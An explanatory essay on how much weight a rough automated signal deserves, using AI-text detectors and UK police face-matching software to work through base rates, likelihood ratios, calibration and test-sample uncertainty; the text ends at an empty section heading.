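# How much weight to give a rough automated signal in a decision

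## Flags, error rates and what it means to give a signal weight

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, scans into tumour or no tumour, and essays into human or machine writing. Most users know that classifiers make mistakes, but teachers, editors, moderators, police officers and clinicians still have to decide individual cases using the output and whatever else they know. How much the output should sway them depends on how often the classifier errs, in which direction, and how likely the suspected thing was before anyone ran the program. Medical statisticians have long done this arithmetic for screening tests, and it applies to any yes-or-no signal.

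Suppose a reviewer at a fiction magazine has three hundred submissions to read. Real magazines face similar queues. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) quotes Neil Clarke, editor of the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, as saying that submissions rose from about 1,100 a month in 2021 to twice that by February 2023, after chatbots became widely available, and that he had to close the submission portal for a time. One story in the reviewer's pile strikes her as oddly smooth, and she half suspects that a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, wrote it. She pastes the story into a detector, a classifier for machine-written text, and the detector flags it.

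### From a score to a flag

A flag usually depends on a score that rises as the text looks more like the machine writing in the detector's training data. The flag appears when the score passes a cutoff. Turnitin says its detector, which many universities use, gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1 and labels every sentence above the cutoff as AI. The instructor then sees the percentage of sentences with that label, but Turnitin hides any result between 1% and 19% because human writing might well have produced it.

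A lower cutoff catches more machine text but also wrongly flags more human text. GPTZero, another detector, sorts documents into "AI", "Mixed" and "Human" and attaches a low, medium or high confidence to each verdict. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's rate of false alarms on whole essays was very low for the "AI" label alone, and rose about tenfold when "Mixed" also counted as AI and lower confidence sufficed. When the research organisation Epoch AI had language models imitate particular authors, Pangram, a third detector, missed 10.1% of the imitations, or 6.1% if a "Mixed" verdict counted as a catch. An error rate therefore describes a detector at a particular cutoff, and makes little sense if quoted without that cutoff.

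Two rates describe a detector's errors. The true-positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. Some papers, including *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), report the false-negative rate instead of the true-positive rate. This is the share of machine-written texts that the detector misses, or 100% minus the true-positive rate.

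OpenAI's 2023 detector is a convenient example because the company published both its detection rate and its false positive rate. OpenAI announced the free tool on 31 January 2023 in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*. It was a language model with extra training on pairs of human and AI texts about the same topic. On a "challenge set" of English texts, it flagged 26% of the AI-written ones and 9% of the human ones. OpenAI had set the cutoff to keep false positives low, which meant missing more AI-written texts. It told users not to make the tool their primary means of deciding, and called it very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters. On 20 July 2023 the company withdrew it, citing its low accuracy. Reported error rates for leading detectors are now far lower. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram 4.1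 caught about 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones, though one of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. The old classifier is still the better example to learn from, because its flag carries some information but not nearly enough to settle most cases alone.

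### What the flag does to a suspicion

The reviewer needs the chance that a machine wrote the flagged story. This depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all submissions that a machine wrote. The 26% and 9% are only the chances that the detector flags a machine-written text and a human-written one. A flagged text is therefore not 91% certain to be AI just because the detector flags only 9% of human texts, and the true chance can be far lower when machine-written texts are rare.

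Tarran (2023), in *OpenAI's text classifier won't calm fears about AI-written homework*, calculates how likely it is that homework flagged by OpenAI's tool was machine-written. The example uses 1,000 pieces of homework and a base rate of 5%, roughly the share of respondents in a Stanford student poll who said they had handed in ChatGPT's text with few or no edits. The detector flags 13 of the 50 machine-written pieces and about 86 of the other 950. Only 13 of the 99 flagged pieces are therefore machine-written, so a flag means a 13% chance of machine writing. If 17% of homework were machine-written, that chance would rise to 37%, and at 30% it would be a little better than even.

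Redoing the table for every base rate is tedious, and there is a shorter way. It uses odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25; a probability of 50% is odds of 1. The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an output is if a machine wrote the text than if a person did. For a flag from OpenAI's classifier it is the true-positive rate over the false-positive rate, 0.26/0.09, or about 2.9. The absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio too: the detector passes 74% of machine texts and 91% of human ones, and 0.74/0.91 is about 0.81. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes one line:

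posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability before the signal comes in, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. If the reviewer's prior for machine writing is 20%, her prior odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 2.9 gives posterior odds of 0.72. She then divides the odds by one plus the odds, 0.72/1.72, to get a probability of 42%.

| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior after a flag | Posterior after no flag |
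|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 13% | 4% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 42% | 17% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 74% | 45% |

So a reviewer who thought there was a one in five chance that a machine wrote the story should still think, after the flag, that a human author is more likely than not. If the detector had passed the story, she would have had almost no reason to become less suspicious, since it passes three out of four machine-written texts.

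Her prior should start from the base rate but also reflect what she knows about the particular case. The statistician Robert Matthews, whom Tarran quotes, objects that a student could fairly complain if his guilt were decided by how many other students cheat, and says the estimate should concern this student and this assignment. The reviewer can start with the base rate for the queue and raise it because the prose is oddly smooth. She can then apply the flag's 2.9, unless that smoothness is also what triggered the detector, in which case she would be counting the same evidence twice.

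Szolovits (1999), in *Detectors should be characterized by likelihood ratios, not posterior probabilities*, explained why software that detects computer break-ins should keep the likelihood ratio separate from the prior instead of displaying a posterior. A colleague had shown a report containing the line "Certainty: 60", meaning that the detector's designer expected 60% of its alarms to be real attacks. Szolovits replied that the designer can't know this without knowing where people will install the detector. He imagined an excellent detector with a likelihood ratio of 100. On a student's home computer with a dial-up connection, where the prior odds of a break-in are 1 to 10,000, an alarm means about a 1% chance of an attack. On a machine in the IT office, after angry hackers have threatened to bring the system down, the prior odds might be 1 to 2, and the same alarm means about a 98% chance.

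The people who test a detector supply the likelihood ratio, and the people who use it supply the prior. A signal's measured weight is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that its error rates support. Taking the logarithm turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so each piece of evidence adds weight to one side or the other. A flag from OpenAI's classifier adds a modest weight on the side of machine writing, and a pass adds a much smaller one on the human side. A detector that flagged human and machine text equally often would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and therefore a weight of zero.

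### Why accuracy cannot set the weight

Companies that sell detectors tend to advertise accuracy instead, which is the share of all verdicts that are correct. GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* puts its accuracy at 95% to 99.5%, and Pangram claims 99.98%. But accuracy depends heavily on the mix of texts in the test, as the linguist Emily Bender (2026) points out in *Pangram is not an oracle*. On a test set that is half machine writing, the two rates for OpenAI's classifier work out to an accuracy of 58.5%. On a set with 5% machine writing, the same rates work out to almost 88%. A program that never flagged anything would be more accurate on the second set, at 95%.

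A test set can also consist entirely of one kind of text. Bender reproduces a post in which Pangram reported 99.8% accuracy on 1,000 texts, all generated by one Google model. A program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Another Pangram post reported no false positives on 25,996 student essays, all written by humans, a result that a program that flagged nothing would have matched. Bender regards a perfect result as a reason to suspect the test. Even if both results are sound, a likelihood ratio requires both rates, ideally measured on comparable texts at the same cutoff. Outside a purpose-built test, accuracy can't be calculated, because nobody knows the true share of machine writing in a pile of submissions. Wheeler (2026), in *Pangram is good*, makes this point against GPTZero's advertising and asks for the false-positive and false-negative rates instead.

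Even with a fixed mix of human and machine texts, accuracy doesn't show how much weight a flag deserves. On a test set split evenly between the two, OpenAI's detector flags 26% of machine texts and 9% of human ones. A hypothetical cautious detector flags 18% and 1%, and a hypothetical oversensitive one flags 99% and 82%. All three have an accuracy of 58.5%, but their flags have likelihood ratios of 2.9, 18 and 1.2. For the reviewer with a prior of 20%, a flag from the cautious detector would raise the probability of machine writing to 82%, while a flag from the oversensitive one would raise it only to 23%.

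### What "98% AI" means on the screen

Many detectors show a percentage as well as a flag, or in place of one. A reviewer whose screen reads "98% AI" still needs to consider priors, and for several products the number does not even measure the chance that a machine wrote the story, which is the obvious reading. Turnitin's percentage is the share of the evaluated sentences that passed the cutoff, so a person's essay that the detector misjudges throughout would also show a figure near 100%. GPTZero's is the model's probability for the document, and the company warns against reading it as a share of the text. Originality.ai, another vendor, calls its score a "confidence signal" in *Human-Written Content Flagged as AI* and says that a high one does not prove machine authorship.

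Readers confuse a detector's percentage with its confidence, and this has consequences for writers. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer says someone accused him of using AI because Pangram had labeled about 300 words of an old post "100% AI" with high confidence. He says he wrote every word. When he entered the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including the disputed passage, Pangram labeled it 100% human, again with high confidence. He complains that many people take the percentage for the degree of certainty, when it is supposed to be the portion of the text that a machine wrote and the confidence appears separately underneath.

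When the number is the model's own probability, it deserves trust only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 98% of texts scored at 98% are machine-written. OpenAI cautioned that classifiers like its own are poorly calibrated on texts unlike their training data, and sometimes make wrong predictions with extremely high confidence. In late 2022, the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from a book she had published in 2019, and one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one of them. The computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch gave NPR a likely explanation: many detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, and text from the model's training data, which may include published books, is unusually predictable to it.

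Even a well-calibrated score depends on the base rate in the data used to calibrate it. If a vendor calibrates its detector perfectly on a collection that is half machine writing, the texts scoring 98% will include 49 machine texts for every human one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 49. Suppose the detector is then used on a queue where 5% of submissions are machine-written. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by 49 gives odds of about 2.6 to 1, or a probability of 72%. The score is still strong evidence, but more than a quarter of the writers who receive it would be innocent. Szolovits describes a related problem with combining probabilities that already include a prior. A radiologist reports 80% lung cancer and 20% valley fever, a fungal infection, while the laboratory reports 60% lung cancer and 40% tuberculosis. The physician cannot sensibly merge the two reports because each specialist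 has already included his own prior. A reviewer who averages "98% AI" with her own hunch has the same problem.

### The weight people give

The weight that a detector's error rates support can differ from the weight people actually give its flags. The first is calculated from measured error rates, which are themselves estimates with a margin of error. The second depends on behaviour, including automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output against better evidence. Both can be expressed as the logarithm of the factor by which a flag changes the odds. Suppose a reviewer would have given a story a 20% chance of being machine-written, but after the flag she puts the chance at 90%. She has moved the odds from 1 to 4 up to 9 to 1, a factor of 36, while the error rates of OpenAI's classifier support a factor of 2.9. If she ignores the flag, the factor is 1, and she loses the little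 information the detector provided.

How much weight a signal was given is hard to tell from a single decision. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than twenty years' experience, told NPR that a prospective client wrote to her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample, which she says she wrote herself. She did not get the job. The client confirmed the screening but said that experience and fit had decided the matter, while McGraw believes she lost the work because of the flags. Both may be sincere. To find out how much the flags mattered, one would have to compare many such decisions on samples of similar quality, some flagged and some not.

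## Measuring the error rate where the signal will be used

OpenAI measured its 26% and 9% rates on texts it chose. The fiction reviewer receives different texts, written by aspiring authors or by whichever chatbots are popular at the time, and either rate could be far off for those. Before she multiplies her odds by 2.9, she should test the detector on stories like the ones she receives, or find someone who has.

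### Setting up the test

She first has to say exactly what she is looking for. A magazine might reject only stories that a machine composed, or also those that a person wrote and a machine tidied up, and the same detector has different error rates under the two policies. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) measures this on peer reviews, researchers' assessments of papers submitted to a conference. Some conferences forbid reviewers to use language models at all, while others let them polish their own prose with one. When models polished human-written reviews, the detector Pangram labelled 3.1% of them "AI" and 74.7% "Human". The 3.1% are false accusations if the conference allows polishing, and the 74.7% are missed violations if it doesn't.

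Some policies depend on how much of an essay is machine-written, and testing a detector for that use requires essays where the amount is known. In a study covered by Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* (2026), Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 sample essays through Turnitin. The results suggest that Turnitin may overstate light use of chatbots and understate heavy use.

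Next the reviewer needs stories whose origin she knows without using the detector. The easiest way to be sure that stories are human-written is to take them from old submissions, since those from 2019 predate ChatGPT. Saha and colleagues likewise used 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier. She has to generate the machine-written stories herself, with several current models and the kinds of prompts a would-be contributor might use. Labelling the test stories with a second detector would only show how often the two programs agree, though it would be quicker.

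The test stories should also resemble the ones she will judge. If she takes the human-written ones from back issues, an editor will have chosen and corrected them, and the detector may behave differently on the rougher writing in a submission queue. Old rejected manuscripts are better, if the magazine kept them.

She should settle the cutoff before the test begins. If she tries ten cutoffs on the same stories and keeps the one with the fewest errors, part of its success is luck with those stories. She can avoid this by choosing the cutoff on one set, the calibration set, and measuring the errors on another. Saha and colleagues did this with three open-source detectors. They chose cutoffs at which no detector flagged any human review in a calibration set from the 2013–2015 meetings of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and then tested on other reviews, including later ones from other conferences.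 Fast-DetectGPT, the best of the three, flagged 0.2% of the new human reviews, close to its calibration rate of zero. But it also flagged 4.6% of the polished ones, a kind of text that the calibration set did not contain. It caught nearly all machine-written reviews from two older models, but only about 70% when newer models wrote them from more varied prompts.

The study doesn't show how often these detectors would wrongly flag real reviewers today. Its human reviews are at least nine years old, and the researchers wrote the polishing prompts themselves. Pangram's false-positive rate on polished reviews also depended on the chatbot. It was 0.5% when GPT-5 did the polishing and 5.5% when a Qwen model did. Pangram flagged none of the unpolished human reviews, but these are public, and Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the company may have trained its detector on them.

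Finally, the reviewer counts false positives and false negatives separately and records the detector's version and cutoff. A vendor can change the program without changing its name, and her error rates apply only to the version she tested.

### How many stories she needs

Suppose the detector flags 18 of 200 old human stories, or 9%. Another 200 from the same archive might have produced 12 flags, or 24. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. Here it runs from about 6% to 14%. Even if the detector catches exactly 26% of machine-written stories, the likelihood ratio of a flag could be from 1.9 to 4.3. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases, so the reviewer would need about 800 human stories for a margin of two percentage points either way,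 and about 3,200 for a margin of one.

Flater (2019) warns in *Unreliable evidence in binary classification problems* that when a test finds no errors, the simplest interval formula gives a width of zero, as if the result were certain. It is better to ask which true error rates would make such a result unlikely. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of human stories, the chance that it passes 150 in a row is 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make that less likely, so 0 errors in 150 cases gives an upper bound of 2% at 95% confidence. For other test sizes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Supporting a claim of at most 1 false flag in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 human texts with no flags, and a claim of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

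Conferences need bounds this tight because they handle so many texts. NeurIPS received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025, and Saha and colleagues point out that a false-positive rate of 0.1% could mean 75 wrongful accusations.

Many published tests are far smaller. NPR reported on a June 2026 study that compared four detectors, Turnitin, GPTZero, Copyleaks and Pangram, on 160 academic papers, 40 of each kind: human, machine-written, mixed, and mixed with the machine's sections reworked to sound more human. The human papers were graduate theses from before ChatGPT, and Pangram found no AI text in any of them. With only 40 theses, though, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 7%. Pangram was also right about 37 of the 40 mixed papers, a success rate with an interval of about 80% to 97%. A university could reasonably conclude that Pangram works well on long papers like these,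 but it could not assign a flag a likelihood ratio of several hundred.

Flater shows how small counts can make the weakest evidence look the strongest. Bogofilter, a spam filter, scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. It let through a spam message titled "urgent buy recommendation" because the message contained words such as "highly", "initial" and "medical". Those words had appeared two or three times in the legitimate training mail and never in the spam, so the filter treated them as strong evidence that the message was legitimate, while ignoring words that had appeared dozens of times. Flater considers calculating an interval for the likelihood ratio and using the value closest to 1, but the method he tried did not solve the problem. A test that came up positive only once in 100 cases, and happened to be right, still got a likelihood ratio of at least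 2.5, almost as high as the ratio for a flag from OpenAI's detector.

All these calculations assume the errors are independent. Ten stories by one author provide less evidence than ten stories by ten authors, because a detector that misclassifies one story because of its author's style will probably misclassify others. The same applies to passages within one text. Saha and colleagues warn against extrapolating their 3% false-positive rate for short polished reviews to whole papers, which Pangram classifies passage by passage.

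### Different cutoffs and different groups

An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups, and those differences can depend on the cutoff. British police search for unknown suspects by comparing a picture, often from CCTV, with the custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the search software, which is made by Cognitec. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody images. The database held another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches. It held none in another 3,914, so any match above the cutoff in those searches was false.

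| Cutoff | True matches found | False matches, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

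At a cutoff of 0.80, the overall false match rate of 2.7% greatly understates the rate for Black women and greatly overstates it for white men. At 0.90 the false matches disappear, but the software starts to miss more true matches for some groups than for others. It finds 98% of them for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

These figures come from few people. The laboratory gives the overall 2.7% a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, about twice what 3,914 independent searches would produce, because the searches reuse the same 401 faces. They carry about as much information as a thousand independent searches. The 9.9% for Black women comes from 60 volunteers and has an approximate interval of 5% to 15%. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, write that the system produces false positives for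 Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women at certain settings. The gap is real, but the multiple of 100 is uncertain because the rate for white women was 0.1%, with an equally large standard error.

Small groups can also make real differences hard to detect. The laboratory's criteria count a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The laboratory found the differences in false matches at 0.85 too small to assess, although the rate was 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for every other group in the table. Testing fewer volunteers would produce fewer significant differences, so more systems would pass. Publishing each group's rate with its interval is safer.

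A false match harms people in the database, who could become suspects. Which of them are falsely matched also depends on whom the police search for, because most false matches belong to the same demographic group as the person in the picture. When the laboratory gave each combination of sex and ethnicity an equal share of the searches, at a cutoff of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches and white men 4%. When searches were in proportion to arrests, Black women made up 9% and white men 29%.

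### The dispute over the cutoff

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the cutoff enough to reduce the bias considerably, and the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing investigative leads, and within weeks the council lowered the cutoff. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, heard nothing of this for over a year. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the office, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

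The fall from 56% to 14% includes both true and false matches, so it doesn't show how many true matches the police lost. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the share of true matches found by only 7 percentage points, but in police use it removed three quarters of the results. Perhaps many of those results were false. Or perhaps blurry CCTV stills score so much lower than good photographs that the higher cutoff also removed many true matches. To find out, the police would need a sample of real searches for which they had established the right answer by other means.

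The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which cutoff is in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the operational setting the software returns the true match in over 99% of searches where there is one to find. If that figure comes from the laboratory's table, the cutoff is about 0.80 or lower, where false matches start to increase. The Home Office says the bias is confined to "a limited set of circumstances" and that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every potential match. The laboratory tested only the software, so its figures don't measure how many false matches those checks catch.

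The test results also don't show how the software performs on the full database, which holds about 19 million images, roughly a hundred times as many as the test. Each additional face is another chance of a lookalike. Computer Weekly reported that in an earlier National Physical Laboratory test of a different system, the software falsely matched one person in 6,000 when the watchlist held 10,000 faces, and one in 60,000 with a smaller list. That test found no significant differences between groups at a cutoff of 0.6. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*, the laboratory's Tony Mansfield told MPs that bias against Black people did appear at lower settings, though he believed the police did not use those settings.

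The rates may not apply to newer software either. The database runs version 5.5 of Cognitec's program, and the company told Biometric Update that later versions are more accurate and much less biased (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has also bought a replacement from another supplier.

### Why a published rate may not carry over

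Reviewers and teachers rarely have time to run their own tests, so they rely on published error rates. Those rates can be accurate for the cases tested and still be wrong for the case at hand, often because the test cases were too easy. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that Epoch AI tested three detectors and found near-perfect detection of text from simple prompts. When the models imitated a particular author, the detectors missed up to one machine-written text in five, and between 24% and 29% in scientific writing. A student who pastes an old essay into a chatbot and asks for another in the same style is closer to the harder test.

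People who want to escape detection can also run their text through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites machine prose to look human. When Saha and colleagues ran machine-written reviews through a popular one, the three open-source detectors flagged none of them. Pangram had labelled all of the reviews "AI" before humanizing, and afterwards it labelled 44.6% "AI" and 48.2% "Mixed". Reviewers who polish their own text with a chatbot, as the rules allow, might also humanize it to be safe, but this made GPTZero far more likely to flag them. It labelled 3% of polished reviews "AI" before humanizing and 65.6% after.

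Detectors can also fall behind the models. In the study of 160 papers, three of the four detectors did worst on the entirely machine-written papers, which should have been the easiest to catch. The researchers had generated these papers with OpenAI's Deep Research tool, and the machine sections of the mixed papers with the simpler GPT-4o. Turnitin reported 0% AI text for 21 of the 40 papers and withheld its figure for the other 19 because it was below 20%. GPTZero and Copyleaks found 14% on average, and Pangram found 86%. The researchers think the difference may be because Deep Research is more advanced. That tool is now old, and the study doesn't cover its successors. The University of Kentucky advises its teachers in *AI Detectors* that a detector's performance can change within a semester as companies release and update models.

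Error rates also depend on the length of the text. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told NPR that its detector can make mistakes, particularly when it has little text to judge. According to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*, detectors in Jabarian and Imas's audit generally did better on novel excerpts and résumés than on short texts. *Trusting AI to detect AI* (2026), a test of 13 detectors, found acceptable results on long theses but failures on short coursework and computer code, with a bias against texts from science and engineering. A university that validated its detector on dissertations would therefore learn little about how it performs on weekly assignments.

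The best-known case of an error rate that did not carry over to other writers involves people writing in a second language. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged more than half of these essays as machine-written, though they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors at the time looked for predictable wording, and people with smaller vocabularies write more predictably. The finding does not apply to every detector, though it is still repeated as if it did. Yang Jiang and colleagues at the testing company ETS later trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, and found no bias against non-native speakers. Translation is a newer risk. Someone who writes in her own language and has a chatbot translate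 it may set off a detector even though all the ideas are hers, and Saha and colleagues found similar false-positive rates on translated and polished reviews. A magazine with contributors from many countries should test their work as a separate group.

### When people check only the flagged cases

It is hard for an organisation to calculate a detector's error rates from its own records, because people investigate the flagged cases and leave the others alone. In Tarran's example, a machine wrote 50 of 1,000 pieces of homework. OpenAI's detector flags 13 of those 50 and 86 of the 950 human pieces. If teachers investigate only the flagged pieces, they learn that 13 of the 99 flags were right, but not that the detector missed 37 machine-written pieces.

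Suppose the teachers also investigate a random tenth of the unflagged pieces, and find about 4 written by machines and 86 by students. Pooling these with the flagged pieces gives badly wrong rates. The detector appears to catch 13 of 17 machine-written pieces, or 76%, and to flag 86 of 172 human ones, or 50%. Flagged pieces are over-represented in the pool because the teachers checked all of them but only a tenth of the rest. Counting each unflagged piece ten times corrects this. The detection rate becomes 13 in 53, or about 25%, and the false-positive rate 86 in 946, or 9%. The random tenth requires 90 extra investigations, but without it the teachers could not estimate the detection rate.

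Police figures on live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist, have the same gap. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts were correct, with a false-positive rate of 0.0003%. Hardly any passers-by are on the watchlist, so the police can calculate this rate without identifying everyone who walks past. But they can't tell from the alerts how many people on the watchlist the cameras failed to recognise.

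Even the required checks on custody database searches are often missing. Forces must audit 1% of their search records, but LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that 22 forces sent an incomplete return or none, and that seven had not appointed an auditor. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that the police inspectorate looked into the searches in 2026 and could not establish with certainty whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

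## Turning the error rate into a weight

Suppose the fiction reviewer tests her detector on 200 machine-written stories and 200 human ones, and it flags 52 of the machine-written stories and 18 of the human ones. These are OpenAI's rates again, 26% and 9%, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 2.9. When the detector flags a story, she should often multiply her odds that it is machine-written by less than 2.9, because her test was small and the detector may react to the same smooth prose that made her suspicious. She can work out roughly how much less.

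### Adding up evidence

During the Second World War, Alan Turing and his colleagues at Bletchley Park had to combine many small clues about the settings of the German navy's Enigma cipher machines. Multiplying likelihood ratios by hand was slow, so they added logarithms instead. They called a factor of ten a "ban", after Banbury, where printers made their worksheets. A tenth of a ban was a "deciban". I. J. Good, Turing's statistical assistant, developed the idea after the war under the name "weight of evidence". He thought a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence a person could notice.

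weight in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

Adding ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten, and adding three roughly doubles them. A flag with a ratio of 2.9 weighs 4.6 decibans. Prior odds go on the same scale, where even odds are 0 and the reviewer's prior of 20% is −6.0. Adding the flag's 4.6 to her prior gives −1.4, which converts to the same 42% she got by multiplying.

If the detector passes the story, the ratio is 0.81 and the weight is −0.9. The two weights differ in size because the detector passes most stories of either kind, so a pass is weak evidence. About five independent passes would cancel one flag. If two independent detectors with these rates disagree about a story, their verdicts add up to 3.7 decibans in favor of machine writing, which would raise the reviewer's 20% to 37%.

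Many scoring systems add points for every signal that fires, ignore the passes, and act when the total reaches a limit. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, shows what goes wrong when the number of signals varies from case to case. In his example, a fifth of all cases have some property, and each source reports it in 90% of the cases that have it and in 20% of those that don't. If two out of three sources report it, the probability is 39%. If two out of six do, the points total is the same but the probability is about 0.1%, because four fairly reliable sources did not report the property. Wu calls this count-scale drift, and it gets worse as the sources get better, since a good source rarely misses the property. The drift is milder with detectors as weak as the reviewer's, where two flags out of three give 63% and two out of six give 48%.

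A pass counts only if the detector analyzed the story. If the detector gives no result because the story is too short, the missing result has no weight, provided human and machine stories are equally likely to be that short.

### A ratio for each band of scores

The ratio of 2.9 is an average over all flagged scores, from just above the cutoff to the maximum. If the detector displays the score, the reviewer can split this range into bands and calculate a ratio for each one by dividing the share of machine-written test stories that score in the band by the share of human-written ones that do.

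The difference can be large. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of police face-matching software, subtracting neighbouring rows of the results shows how often a match scored in each band when the person pictured was in the database and when they were not.

| Score of the match | Person in database | Person not in database | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 91.9% | 0.0% | no finite value |
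| 0.85 to 0.90 | 5.5% | 0.2% | about 27 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.64 |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 0.05 |
| Below 0.75 | 0.5% | 86.9% | 0.006 |

A police force with a cutoff of 0.80 would divide 99.0% by 2.7% and get a ratio of about 37 for any match. But a match that scores between 0.80 and 0.85 has a ratio of 0.64, so it slightly lowers the odds that the person is in the database. This band contains only about 56 true matches and 98 false ones, many of them from the same faces, so the real ratio could be a little above 1, but it is very unlikely to be near 37. Each band's ratio could be different for blurry CCTV stills.

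Narrow bands contain few test cases, so their ratios vary a lot by chance. If a higher band has a lower ratio than the band below it, the reviewer should normally merge the two. She should also set the band limits before she looks at the results, for the same reason she sets a cutoff in advance.

Bands can also be based on something other than the score. Wu proposes sorting sources into "reliability buckets" by features anyone can check, then estimating error rates separately for each bucket. He does not use a language model's self-reported confidence, because it is poorly calibrated. In the system he describes, the features are whether a document is long enough to be informative and whether the model gave a grounded reason for its answer. A reviewer could similarly group stories by length and give a flag on a ten-page story more weight than a flag on a one-page story. Wu points out that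 the bucket itself may be evidence. If machine-written submissions tend to be longer than human ones, a story's length shifts the odds before the detector runs, and the ratio within the bucket does not include that shift.

### Discounting for a small test

The 95% interval for the detector's false-positive rate is about 6% to 14%, which alone would put the ratio between 1.9 and 4.3. The 26% true-positive rate also comes from a small sample. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates gives a ratio between about 1.8 and 4.8, so a reviewer who starts at 20% could end up between 30% and 54%.

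She still needs a single number, the probability that the detector would flag this story if a person had written it. Since she doesn't know the true false-positive rate, that probability is the average of the possible rates, weighted by how plausible each one is after her test. A simple way to get this average is to add one imaginary flag and one imaginary pass to each half of the test, a smoothing that Wu recommends for his buckets. Her rates become 53 in 202 and 19 in 202, and the ratio falls from 2.9 to 2.8. The correction hardly matters with 200 stories of each kind. If she had tested only 20 of each and seen 5 flags and 2 flags, the correction would reduce the ratio from 2.5 to 2.0.

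Flater also considered a more cautious rule, which takes the end of the interval closer to 1 and would give the reviewer a ratio of 1.8, or 2.4 decibans. He tested a version of this rule on spam by rewriting Bogofilter's scoring so that each word received the most cautious ratio its counts allowed. He then ran the old and new scoring on the Ling-Spam corpus, which has about 2,900 messages, 17% of them spam. The new scoring left fewer messages undecided but classified them less accurately, and a significant number of spam messages scored as low as legitimate mail. It is unclear whether the cautious ratios caused this, because Flater also changed which words the filter considered and how it combined them.

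A better reason not to use the cautious rule automatically is that it can lead the reviewer to allow for the same harm twice. The rule gives a flag less weight because wrongly accusing an author is worse than missing a machine-written story, but that is also a good reason to demand a higher probability before rejecting anything. It is clearer to keep the weight as a best estimate and put the caution into the threshold for rejection. The low end of the interval is still useful as a check. If she would accept the story at 1.8 and reject it at 2.8, her decision depends on the size of her test.

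### When the test finds no errors

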